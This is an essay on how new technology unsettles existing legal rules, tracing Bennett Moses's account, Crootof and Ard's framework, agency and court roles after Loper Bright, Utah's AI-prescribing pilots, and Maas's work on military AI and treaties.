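# How technological change makes law obsolete, and how AI governance might be designed to withstand it

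## How new technology unsettles existing rules: Bennett Moses's 2007 account

Legal rules rest on assumptions about what people can do. A traffic code limits speed but not altitude because it assumes that cars go fast and stay on the ground. When a new technology changes what people can do, an old rule may become unclear, cover harmless conduct, miss harmful conduct, or no longer serve a purpose. Lawyers have written about this problem since the railways, and two American treatises on railway law had appeared by 1858. Legislators now face it as they try to regulate artificial intelligence while the systems keep changing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes continuous calls for lawmakers to "future proof" the law against generative AI. It opposes those calls, arguing that the best tools are the existing, general ones of the common law and that statutes written for a particular technology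 tend to be brittle.

People often complain that law lags behind technology and cannot catch up. In 1970 an Australian judge described law as "marching with medicine but in the rear and limping a little". In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) collected similar images from writing on railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, and noticed that hardly anyone had tried to explain why they seemed apt. Taken literally, the metaphor implies that the progress of law and technology can be measured along the same track. It also exaggerates how often law falls behind. Her earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), points out that most inventions require no change in the law, since killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

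Courts often extend old rules to new technologies without difficulty. Bennett Moses's companion essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), cites a Massachusetts court that readily treated a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. Still, she thought the metaphor captured something true. Legal problems do cluster around some new technologies, in fields that otherwise have little in common, and she wanted to know what those technologies share.

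### Newly possible conduct

Bennett Moses begins her answer by defining technology. People use the word for tools, factories, applied science, and even bureaucracy and law. She took a narrower sense from Donald Schön, who in 1967 defined technology as any tool, technique, product, process or method that extends human capability. The reference to capability is the useful part for lawyers. The state of technology limits what people can do, make and form relationships around, and law further limits what they are allowed to. Nobody needs to decide whether to allow something until it becomes possible.

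A single technology can change several things at once. IVF let infertile couples bear a genetically related child, created a new line of business, and placed human embryos outside the body, where people could test, store and fight over them. An electric can opener also extends human capability, but it enables no new conduct that rules need to address. Bennett Moses focuses on technologies that cause legal problems directly, so she also leaves aside the gradual process in which many small inventions reshape an economy and the changed economy prompts new laws.

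Bennett Moses sorted that trouble into four problems:

- There may be a need for special laws to ban, restrict, encourage or coordinate the new conduct.
- Existing law may be uncertain in its application to that conduct.
- Existing rules may be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, covering conduct they have no reason to cover or missing conduct they have reason to cover.
- Existing rules may be obsolete.

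The most familiar of Bennett Moses's four problems is the need for special laws. Railways killed workers and concentrated economic power, and legislatures responded with safety statutes. Special laws can also promote a technology, as when governments subsidised railways and high-performance computing or required health insurers to pay for IVF. Others, such as traffic rules and technical standards, coordinate behaviour, since drivers mostly need to agree on a side of the road and care less which side it is. What counts as a "need" depends on values, and Bennett Moses offered no test for it. She had more to say about the other three problems, which concern existing rules.

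### Uncertainty, and how "mother" came apart

Bennett Moses used "legal uncertainty" to mean doubt about the legal consequences of conduct when everyone agrees on the facts. It exists when lawyers disagree about the answer or strong arguments support more than one. Novelty alone does not produce it. Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

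Sometimes a new thing fits no existing category well. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the mother custody in their best interests. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. In 1992 the state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property and weighed the two parents' interests directly. The three courts took different approaches even though the facts were not in dispute. In other cases a new thing fits two categories at once. A lift operator was arguably both the occupier of a building and a common carrier (a business that transports the public), and the two bodies of law had never before applied to the same person.

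The third kind of doubt arises when a category itself becomes ambiguous. Before IVF, adoption aside, a child's mother was the woman who bore it, who was necessarily also its genetic mother. IVF made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the pregnancy, so a rule that gives custody to a child's "mother" without defining the word could now mean either woman. Bennett Moses added the woman who raises the child and the woman who arranged for its conception as further possibilities.

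Better drafting can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Bennett Moses drew on two philosophers who used the phrase "open texture" for different things. H.L.A. Hart meant the vagueness of ordinary words. For example, "vehicle" plainly covers a working car but less plainly covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. A drafter can reduce this vagueness by listing what counts, though that makes the rule longer and more complicated. Friedrich Waismann meant that however carefully someone writes a sentence, a case may later arise that the words do not settle, such as Bennett Moses's example of a finch that spontaneously explodes.

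The uncertainty about "mother" is an example of what Waismann called open texture. One can hardly fault a lawmaker in 1800 for leaving the word undefined. The woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother too, so the lawmaker could not have foreseen the question of which one the law meant. Now that they can be two different women, a legislature or a court can settle which one the word refers to.

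### The park, the bubble car and the hover car

A rule can also be clear and still produce the wrong result. Bennett Moses illustrated this with a stock example from legal philosophy, a sign reading "no vehicles in the park".

Someone who makes such a rule usually has several goals. Fewer vehicles will mean less noise, which will please the people in the park, who may then vote for the official who put up the sign. The ban may also protect the environment, which the official might value for its own sake. But the rule only makes these outcomes more likely. A protest march or a low-flying aeroplane will spoil the quiet without breaking the rule. So every rule of this sort is somewhat over-inclusive and somewhat under-inclusive from the day it takes effect, to an extent that depends on the goal being considered.

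A rule could instead state the goal directly and forbid noise that disturbs other visitors. This would fit that one goal better than a ban on vehicles, but it would be harder to obey and enforce because someone must judge each case. It may also conflict with another goal, for instance by forcing the same official to cancel a campaign rally. Rule-makers therefore give up some accuracy for clarity, often on purpose.

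Suppose someone invents a "bubble car" that is silent, emits no pollution and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. It is a vehicle, so the sign bans it, although none of the reasons for the ban apply. Suppose someone else invents a noisy, dirty "hover car" that flies over the park instead of driving through it. The sign may well not cover it, although every reason for the ban applies. The bubble car makes the rule over-inclusive and the hover car makes it under-inclusive, even though the rule's wording has not changed. The hover car's owner is also in a better legal position than the bubble car's, because conduct that no rule covers is normally permitted.

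The railways provide a real counterpart to these imaginary cars. In *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842), a Massachusetts court held that railway workers assumed the risk of injury on the job, partly because they seemed best placed to take care. Power brakes and automatic couplers came later, but only the companies could install them, and they had little reason to while this defence protected them from liability. Of 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required the safety equipment and removed the defence for companies that did without it.

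A more recent case concerns the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which forbids employers to discriminate against people with disabilities. It defines disability in terms of an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. This definition fits badly when genetic testing shows that a healthy worker has a raised risk of disease. An employer who turns such a worker away looks much like the employers the ADA targets. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute, said in 1995 that the ADA protected these workers because the employer "regards" them as impaired. The Supreme Court's reading of the statute in *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999) made that view hard to sustain, because "limits" is in the present tense and an employer who worries about a worker's future health is not mistaken about the worker's present condition.

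Carriers could still argue that their genetic risk limited their ability to have children, the ground on which people with HIV had won protection. But not every genetic risk bears on the decision to have children, so the argument would have helped only some carriers.

Congress closed the gap the year after Bennett Moses wrote, with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It wrote a separate rule based on the kind of information an employer uses, rather than widening the definition of disability. The EEOC's *Fact Sheet* lists the information covered, including a person's own genetic tests, those of family members, family medical history and requests for genetic services. Employers with 15 or more staff may not use any of it in employment decisions, whether or not the worker is already ill. A special law, the first item on Bennett Moses's list, therefore repaired a fault of the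 third kind.

The new act's employment provisions came into force on 21 November 2009, as the EEOC's *Genetic Information Discrimination* records, some fourteen years after the agency first tried to reach the same result by interpretation. The act is also limited in scope. It covers employment and, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* explains, health insurers.

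### Three routes to obsolescence

In ordinary speech, calling a law obsolete just means that it is old and bad. Bennett Moses distinguished three ways technology can make a law obsolete.

People may stop doing what a rule regulates. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 so that copyright owners would receive compensation for digital copying at home, which then meant copying onto digital tape. Copying later moved to computers and the internet, which the act's terms do not cover, so the act compensates almost nobody for the copying that now goes on. Nothing in the statute is wrong, though, and Bennett Moses saw no real reason to repeal it.

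Technology can also undermine the reason for a rule while the conduct it governs continues. Under a California provision of 1872, if a wife was living with her husband and he was not impotent, the law conclusively presumed her child legitimate. The likely purpose was to spare families and courts from speculation that no evidence could settle, while still allowing challenges in obvious cases. In 1872, impotence was one of the few obvious cases. Blood tests began to appear in paternity suits in the 1930s, DNA tests later made the answer nearly certain, and the distinction between impotent and fertile husbands stopped making sense. In 1980 the legislature allowed blood tests to rebut the presumption. One might still want to stop a husband from disowning a child he has raised, but that would need a new justification, because the old one depended on uncertainty that testing had largely removed.

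Third, new technology can make a rule harder to enforce. Radar detectors, for example, warn drivers of police speed checks. People still speed and the reasons for the limit still hold, but catching offenders costs more, and some jurisdictions have responded by banning the detectors. Sports authorities have the same difficulty with drugs that no test can detect.

Two of these routes overlap with her previous category, as she partly conceded. If the regulated conduct simply dies out, the leftover rule does no harm. The change matters only when a substitute escapes the rule, which makes the rule under-inclusive. Failed justification is an extreme form of over-inclusiveness. A vehicle ban justified by noise covers too much if a few vehicles become silent, and is obsolete if all of them do. The four problems therefore work better as a checklist than as separate categories, and only the enforcement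 route adds a new kind of problem.

### Why this differs from bad drafting

Laws can be vague, ill-fitting or useless without any technological change, but Bennett Moses thought the problems caused by new technology were different in kind. When a rule fits its purpose poorly on the day it passes, lawmakers have usually accepted the misfit deliberately, for the sake of clarity, speed or compromise. A later invention upsets that balance without anyone having chosen the result. If bubble cars and hover cars had existed when the sign went up, its author might have worded it differently.

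People criticise lawmakers for responding slowly to an invention but seldom for failing to foresee it, because experts predict technology badly and spending more on forecasts would help little. A law based on a mistake about present facts looks careless, because the legislature could have paid to find out the facts.

Bennett Moses similarly distinguished technological change from social change. Social attitudes usually shift gradually, and reformers who cite those shifts tend to argue that the old law was always unjust. Nobody argues that the lack of railway law was unjust before railways existed. Legal problems from new technology also arise early, with its first users. The first American case about harm to an embryo outside the body arose from events in 1973, about five years before the first IVF birth.

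The argument is persuasive for IVF and for "mother". It is less persuasive when a drafter knows that a field is moving fast but not where it is going. That drafter can't predict the particular invention but can predict that there will be one, so leaving no way to revise the rule begins to look like an ordinary mistake. It is unclear which side of her distinction this case falls on.

### Crootof and Ard's reordering

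The American law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard took up the same problem in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021). They also dislike the race metaphor, and they dismiss "law cannot keep up" as facile because existing law handles most new technology most of the time. They classify all the problems that remain as legal uncertainties, of three kinds. Application uncertainties concern what the law is, normative uncertainties what it should be, and institutional uncertainties who should decide.

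A speed limit written for human drivers raises three questions when applied to self-driving cars: whether it covers them, whether it should, and whether a court, a legislature or a road-safety agency should decide. The second answer depends on the limit's purpose. If it exists because people react slowly, it may be pointless for self-driving cars, but if it exists because speed wastes fuel, it is as justified as ever. People often talk past one another because one is answering the first question and another the second.

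Application uncertainty covers roughly what Bennett Moses called uncertainty. Crootof and Ard divide it into gaps, where perhaps no law applies, and overlaps, where several laws do and may conflict. They add that the same case can often be described as either. If one legal regime covers houses and another covers boats, for example, the first houseboat could be seen as falling under both or neither. The natural response to an overlap is to clarify which existing rules govern, whereas new legislation seems more justified if there is a gap. An advocate who wants a particular result will therefore choose the description that supports it, a point Bennett Moses did not bring out.

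Crootof and Ard put over- and under-inclusiveness under their normative heading and largely fold obsolescence into them. The Audio Home Recording Act, which Bennett Moses used as an example of a rule governing conduct that has faded, becomes an example of under-inclusion. This is a fair simplification, given how far her own categories overlapped. Courts have twice confirmed that the act is under-inclusive, holding in 1999 that it did not cover MP3 players and in 2020 that it did not cover the hard drives of in-car entertainment systems. Crootof and Ard also move enforcement under the normative heading. Bennett Moses dwelt on rules that become too costly to enforce, and they add rules that become too cheap to enforce, because a restriction that was tolerable while nobody could police it may become oppressive when somebody can. For example, a car-hire company can enforce the fine print of its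 contracts once it can follow every car by GPS.

Bennett Moses set tax loopholes aside because people design them to exploit the law, whereas railways and IVF were developed for other reasons. This distinction is hard to maintain because some inventors also design technology around the law. The television company Aereo built a new broadcasting system to exploit what it took to be a loophole in copyright law, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2014. A rule with a sharp technical boundary can encourage engineers to design systems that fall just outside it.

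Purposes are also less stable in their account. A new technology may prompt people to reconsider what a rule is for, and they may disagree. The pair's coursebook, *Technology Law* (2025), goes further by defining normative uncertainty as doubt about which legal outcome is desirable on grounds of values or policy, without reference to the rule's original aim.

Crootof and Ard treat the need for special laws as a possible response rather than a problem, alongside stretching old law and rethinking the whole regime. They replace it with a different problem, institutional uncertainty. Bennett Moses had discussed agencies and courts as remedies, but Crootof and Ard treat doubt about them as part of the difficulty. Their example again comes from the railways. In the 1880s Congress wanted to control unfair shipping rates but lacked the economic expertise to set rates and the means to monitor the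 companies daily. It also doubted that ordinary courts, deciding one case at a time, would be quick or competent enough, so in 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to do the job.

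## Why careful drafting is not enough, and what agencies and courts can add

Setting up a commission is an expensive way to cope with a changing industry. It seems cheaper to write a statute that names no particular technology and can stay the same when the technology changes. Bennett Moses counted more than four hundred American and Canadian law review articles that had referred to "technology neutral" laws by 2006, though few explained how to write one.

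People who used the phrase wanted a law to treat competing technologies alike, unless a real difference between them justified treating them differently. (Faxes and emails, for example, differ enough in cost that stricter limits on junk faxes are arguably fair.) They also wanted the law to keep working as technology changed. Bennett Moses thought a careful drafter could usually treat existing technologies fairly, but that no drafter could guarantee fair treatment of technologies nobody had yet imagined.

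### From ABS brakes to the preservation of life

She illustrated the argument with a hypothetical law that requires every vehicle on sale to have ABS, a braking system that stops the wheels from locking. Legislators want vehicles to stop quickly in bad weather to reduce accidents and therefore deaths. But there may be other ways to stop quickly, and the law rules them all out.

The legislature could instead require every vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a road covered by a given depth of water. Any braking system could then compete, and manufacturers could test whether their cars comply. But some cars might fail the test and still save as many lives as good brakes do. Examples are a bubble car, which has poor brakes but harms nothing it hits, and a car whose radar warns of hazards much earlier.

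So the legislature again makes the rule more general. It now requires tests, which the bubble car passes, showing that a vehicle will not have a harmful collision with an object that comes into view at a given distance. Bennett Moses had to turn to science fiction to find technologies that this version would fail to cover but that people would still want to be safe, such as flying cars and the transporter beams of *Star Trek*.

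Only the most general version of the rule, "All must act so as to preserve human life", is sure to cover everything. Bennett Moses called this version ridiculous. It gives a brake engineer no standard to design to, and it leaves open how much safety should give way to cost or other goals. Each more general version of the rule covers more future technologies but gives less guidance to the people who must obey it.

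She advised drafting laws at the highest level of purpose that still works in practice. That level varies with the subject. Car safety rules need more detail than limits on market power, which can be very general because a regulator can ask whether one firm dominates a market without knowing in advance what the firm will sell.

The right level also depends on what people know when they write the law. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, the only way to prevent interference was to put stations on different frequencies. Techniques dating from the 1940s let transmitters share a frequency, which weakened the case for exclusive rights to each frequency. Preventing interference was still a sensible goal, but a law that only stated that goal would not have worked in 1927. So a drafter could follow Bennett Moses's advice perfectly and still write a rule that went out of date.

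She also made a smaller suggestion, that drafters define terms by function and then give examples. Drafters often use a familiar word as shorthand for a wider idea, such as "document" for any preserved communication. In the 1930s the federal rules on exchanging evidence before trial listed documents, books, letters, photographs and similar things, and by 1970 the rule-makers had to add computer data. A functional definition might have avoided that amendment, but it would not have helped with "mother", whose double meaning nobody could foresee.

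### Broad statutes and expert agencies

Bennett Moses concluded that lawmakers should seek neutrality in the legal system as a whole rather than in each statute. *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* similarly treats a law's openness as only one factor in future-proofing, alongside its capacity to anticipate risk and the institutions that enforce it.

In the braking example, the legislature would authorise an agency to regulate the safe design of vehicles. The agency would set the stopping distances and rewrite them when the bubble car appeared. Its regulations would also go out of date, but an agency with technical staff can usually revise them sooner than a legislature can revise a statute. The statute could still fail, because an agency authorised to regulate "vehicles" would have no power over transporter beams.

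The claim about speed is open to challenge. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the administrative law scholar Thomas McGarity, who argued in 1992 that American rulemaking had "ossified". Agencies must analyse costs and benefits, go through internal review and prepare for lawsuits, so many avoid making rules and issue informal guidance instead. This weakens Bennett Moses's case but doesn't overturn it, because Congress is slow too, and an agency that needs three years to change a stopping distance may still be faster.

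The larger change since 2007 is in who decides what an unclear statute means. Bennett Moses relied on *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. She valued the doctrine because it let agencies settle doubts about new technology faster than litigation could.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and can no longer defer to an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. They may still find the agency's view persuasive, especially if it dates from the statute's early years and has stayed the same. The agency's view is therefore least persuasive when a new technology has given the agency a reason to change it.

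Broadband regulation shows the difference. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified cable internet as a lightly regulated "information service" in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice under *Chevron*. The FCC then changed its position in 2015, 2017 and 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright*, decided the classification itself and struck down the 2024 rules. Internet companies may welcome an end to the reversals, but the FCC now has much less room to reclassify the service if the technology changes again.

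After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, fill in details or regulate under a flexible word such as "reasonable". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave proper reasons. The disability statute shows why an express grant matters. In *Sutton*, the Supreme Court observed that Congress had given no agency authority to interpret "disability". Congress gave the EEOC that authority in 2008, so the agency's regulations on the definition now have firmer support than its 1995 guidance had.

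Bennett Moses's vehicle agency could therefore still make safety regulations, because the statute expressly tells it to. But if someone sold a hover car, a court would decide whether it was a "vehicle", perhaps years later. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political significance. A statute drafted in terms of broad purposes may therefore be too general to support an important rule about AI, a problem that Bennett Moses did not discuss.

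### What judges can do with an old rule

Some disputes reach the courts no matter what Congress delegates to agencies. For these, Bennett Moses recommended purposive interpretation, in which judges read a rule in light of its purpose and try to reach the result its makers would have chosen if they had foreseen the new technology.

American courts did something like this with business records. An old rule of evidence let a company prove its accounts without calling the clerk who wrote them, but only if it produced the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers overwrote their records, and companies printed the evidence specially for trial. Read literally, the rule excluded these printouts, so many courts changed it to admit them.

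Judges found that easier because they had made the rule themselves. With a statute they have less freedom, and they may disagree about its purpose. Purposive interpretation works best when a rule has one obvious purpose, but the sign banning vehicles from the park protected quiet, clean air and an official's popularity. Judges who favour different purposes may decide the same case differently.

Legislatures are slow to repeal outdated statutes, so in 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed letting courts treat statutes like their own precedents and in effect repeal those that no longer fitted the surrounding law. He thought rapid technological change made this more necessary.

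Bennett Moses rejected the proposal because it would solve very little. If people have stopped doing what a statute regulates, repeal changes almost nothing. If a statute has become too expensive to enforce, judges are badly placed to weigh the costs. That leaves statutes whose justification has failed, which she thought were rare. A court can recognise them only if it knows what the statute was for. Repeal also cannot extend a rule to an invention it does not cover. She did not count outdated statutes, so her claim that few would qualify is a judgement. Still, people who want to give judges this much more power ought to show that the problem is big enough to need it.

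Agencies and courts may not notice when a new technology needs a law of its own. As Bennett Moses put it, "there were no traffic laws before the invention of the wheel". She assigned the job of noticing to law reform bodies and scholars, and set out a seven-step procedure for finding the problems.

### Seven steps applied to an AI that prescribes

Utah's experiment with AI prescribing is a good test case for the procedure. The state has allowed software from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, chosen from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The steps below test the rules that reserve prescribing to licensed clinicians.

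1. List what the technology makes possible and what it replaces. Software can choose a drug for a patient whom no clinician has seen, and a subscription replaces the appointment.
2. Ask whether to ban or restrict any of this. Utah allowed it for a few drugs, with physicians checking.
3. List the existing rules and their purposes. Licensing rules keep untrained people from prescribing and let the state discipline those who prescribe badly. Malpractice law compensates injured patients.
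4. Ask whether a rule serves its purpose only because the new thing did not exist, or because the old thing did. Reserving prescriptions to clinicians was an obvious way to protect patients when no machine could do the job.
5. Ask whether each rule applies, and note any doubts. Software is not a licensed clinician, so the company needed relief from state rules. The position under federal law is less clear.
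6. Where a rule does not apply, ask whether its purpose suggests that it should. A licensing board can suspend a doctor, but software has no licence to lose.
7. Where a rule does apply, ask whether its purpose supports the result. That depends on why prescribing needs a licence.

If the main reason for a ban is competence, the software's competence can be measured. If it chooses acne creams as safely as clinicians do, banning it from choosing them would be over-inclusive. If the main reason is accountability, a low error rate does not show that the ban is over-inclusive, because an injured patient still needs someone to answer for the mistake. Bennett Moses expected disagreements like this, and her procedure can identify them but not resolve them.

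Accountability is the unsettled part. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello discussed an earlier Utah pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally accountable for it, but she said it was unclear whether Doctronic would be. Courts had not decided the question, mostly because nobody had brought it to them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

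The federal drug statute calls for a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and a state cannot waive federal law. Lawyers could disagree about whether Utah's permission counts as a licence or whether only a person can hold one. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it.

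The procedure also helps expose weak arguments for reform. Someone who thinks doctors should never have had a monopoly on prescribing acne cream may be right, but they could have made the same argument before the software existed. Bennett Moses wanted to separate such arguments from those that depend on the new technology.

Utah left its licensing law unchanged and used a statute that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in consultation with other agencies, relax rules for a particular company. The office's agreement with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months from launch, covers only the service the company proposed, and says that Utah does not endorse the product. Laws that the agreement does not waive still apply, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies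 under them.

This is express delegation with an expiry date, and it has let Utah move quickly. When the renewal pilot began in December 2025, a human doctor still had to write the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Ten months later, the state let software write first prescriptions for acne. A statute that permitted only renewals would already have needed an amendment. The renewal pilot also started under close supervision, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

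The arrangement makes the law less fair, because Utah's relief goes to companies that negotiate for it, while competitors stay under the old rules until they get agreements of their own. By October the state had added two more pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). If such agreements multiply, the law on AI in medicine could become a collection of private bargains.

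### General law or AI law

*Law Proofing the Future* would leave far more to the general rules of the common law. Its best evidence is how much those rules already cover. ChatGPT once falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No person wrote the sentence, but defamation law does not require a human author. The defendant must have published a damaging falsehood and been at fault. In 1983 a Georgia court heard a case about a telephone directory that had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On the same principles, an AI company would be liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learned of the falsehood and could have corrected it but kept publishing it.

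Self-driving cars are harder because a car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to say which part of the system failed. According to the article, this strains negligence law, but courts already have several tools for handling it. They could hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that normally involves it. A federal court let sudden-acceleration claims against Toyota proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug. Courts could also leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance.

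The article argues that specific statutes turn early guesses into law. Ordinary negligence law could deal with a badly built lift, but legislatures added detailed rules on ropes, brakes and operators. Minnesota required licensed lift attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 caused more serious trouble. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into government computers, then in 1996 extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" then arguably made it a crime for an employee to check personal email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow the ban until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

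These examples support the article's argument less well than it suggests. The computer statute did damage partly because its key phrase was so broad, which counts against general wording. For websites that trick customers into buying things, the article relies heavily on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, a broad statute enforced by an agency, much as Bennett Moses recommended. Because the Act does not require proof of intent, it reaches deception that common-law fraud misses.

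Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that general legal principles are not enough, because AI systems are opaque, can change after release and create risks across whole societies. They are responding to the judge Frank Easterbrook, who in 1996 compared internet law to a course on "the law of the horse" and said students would learn more from contracts and torts than from every case involving a horse. The paper distinguishes three kinds of risk: functional risks, such as biased or unexplainable decisions; structural risks, such as disinformation and lost jobs; and relational risks, which arise when companies keep information from users and regulators.

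Structural risks are the hardest for the common law to address. A person defamed by a chatbot can sue, but voters in a country flooded with false stories may have no individual claim and no obvious defendant. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* adds that liability law usually deals with harm that has already happened, while some AI harms have not happened yet. It also warns that risk-based regulation has known problems of its own and assumes that the technology should be used in the first place.

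Currie and colleagues are less convincing on why the rules must be specific to AI. Their editorial illustrates its claims with examples rather than testing them. They point out that a customer-service chatbot becomes much riskier when people use it for mental health advice. That could justify an AI law that continues to apply to a system when its use changes, but it could equally justify stricter rules for anyone who gives mental health advice, human or machine.

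History also weakens the case for leaving matters to judges. Bennett Moses thought the common law could adapt especially well, because judges can distinguish or extend an old precedent, but she warned that it can also fossilise when courts put a new thing into an old category without thinking through the consequences. In Illinois, one decision treated railway lines as a kind of public road, which helped the railway company avoid paying for injured animals. A later decision took the opposite view, and the railway won again. Judges also made the rule in *Farwell*, and after new safety equipment had undermined that rule, it took a statute to limit it.

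## From 2019: Matthijs Maas on military AI and treaties

Bennett Moses's remedies all depend on a state. A legislature can amend a statute, an agency can rewrite its regulations, and the result binds everyone in the country. Treaties have no standing legislature to update them. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The International Court of Justice can settle a dispute about a treaty's meaning only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Powerful states can also leave, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned.

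Submarine warfare is an old example of a treaty rule that failed and nobody repaired. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 made submarines follow the rules for surface warships, so a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. The drafters had put a new machine into an old category, much as the Illinois judges did with railway lines. But a submarine has no room for a captured crew, and it is easy to attack once it surfaces. In the Second World War, German, British and American forces all sank merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on that breach, partly because the Allies had done the same.

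In a 2019 essay, Rebecca Crootof, who later wrote *Structuring Techlaw* with Ard, called treaties that technology has overtaken "jurisprudential space junk." She had argued in *Change Without Consent* (2016) that later customary international law can modify an older treaty without a formal amendment. Customary law arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, so this works best when states can see what the others are doing. It is less promising for military software, which states keep secret.

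### Beyond killer robots

In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, examined how technological change could make rules on military AI obsolete. The international debate at the time centred on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. Many states and campaigners wanted a rule to keep these weapons under "meaningful human control", though they disagreed about what that meant. Maas argued that military AI would make other troubling things possible too. A rule written around LAWS could therefore stay in force while militaries adopted systems it did not cover.

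Maas distinguished two ways in which military AI can disrupt international law. Direct disruption happens when a new capability does not fit existing legal categories. For example, software that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group may not be a weapon, because it fires nothing. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check the legality of each new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers can disagree about whether a ranking program is any of those.

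Indirect disruption happens when a new capability changes states' risks, incentives or values. Nuclear powers rely on submarines that an enemy cannot find. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find them, a treaty limiting missile numbers would still be clear and cover every missile. But a country that feared losing its submarines might want more missiles, and so want to leave the treaty.

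Direct disruption is largely Bennett Moses's account applied to treaties. It covers the uncertain and under-inclusive rules she described, along with new conduct that may need its own law. Maas's main addition is indirect disruption. Bennett Moses had set indirect effects aside and assumed that the legislature wanted its laws to keep working. Maas asked what happens when technology changes what lawmakers want. This matters more for treaties than for statutes, because the states that make a treaty also have to obey it.

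Maas used "innovation-proof governance" to mean governance that is resilient or adaptive to future developments in military AI. A resilient rule keeps working without amendment, so it is usually broad, while an adaptive rule can be detailed if someone has the power to revise it. Maas weighed the advantages and shortcomings of several approaches but offered no definitive blueprint.

Broad rules already cover military AI. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions before a strike. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that this law applies to future weapons as well as existing ones. But like Bennett Moses's "All must act so as to preserve human life", these rules are too broad to specify how long an officer should spend checking a computer's suggestion, or what to check it against.

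A detailed treaty could answer those questions, but its answers would go out of date. Its members could agree in advance on a simplified way to revise it, as states did for parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention. States are wary of agreeing to this because they do not know what changes they will later have to accept. They could instead issue a declaration, which is easier to rewrite because it is not binding.

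### Patching, replacing and eroding international law

In a companion paper, *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Maas described three effects AI could have on international law as a whole.

- **Legal development** means patching the law. States might agree, for example, on how the rules about precautions apply to targeting software.
- **Legal displacement** means replacing the law's practices with automated ones.
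- **Legal destruction** means erosion, in which states stop taking part in a body of law or stop complying with it.

Maas thought international law could in principle develop to deal with many of the problems AI raised. It had adapted to new technologies before, and states can write new agreements or reinterpret old ones. But he expected many gaps in the law to remain in practice, for technical and political reasons. Cyberweapons have no clear physical signature, unlike missile silos, which inspectors can count, so states struggle to agree on what to limit and how to check compliance. And if AI gives the strongest states a large military advantage, they have less reason to accept limits on it, but a treaty without them achieves much less.

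This goes beyond Bennett Moses's three routes to obsolescence. A rule may still regulate conduct that goes on, and still be justified for the world as a whole, but no longer be worthwhile for the states whose compliance matters most. Maas concluded cautiously that particular bodies of international law faced "some risk of obsolescence". He based this forecast on the features of the technology and the interests of states, and in 2019 there was little experience to test it against.

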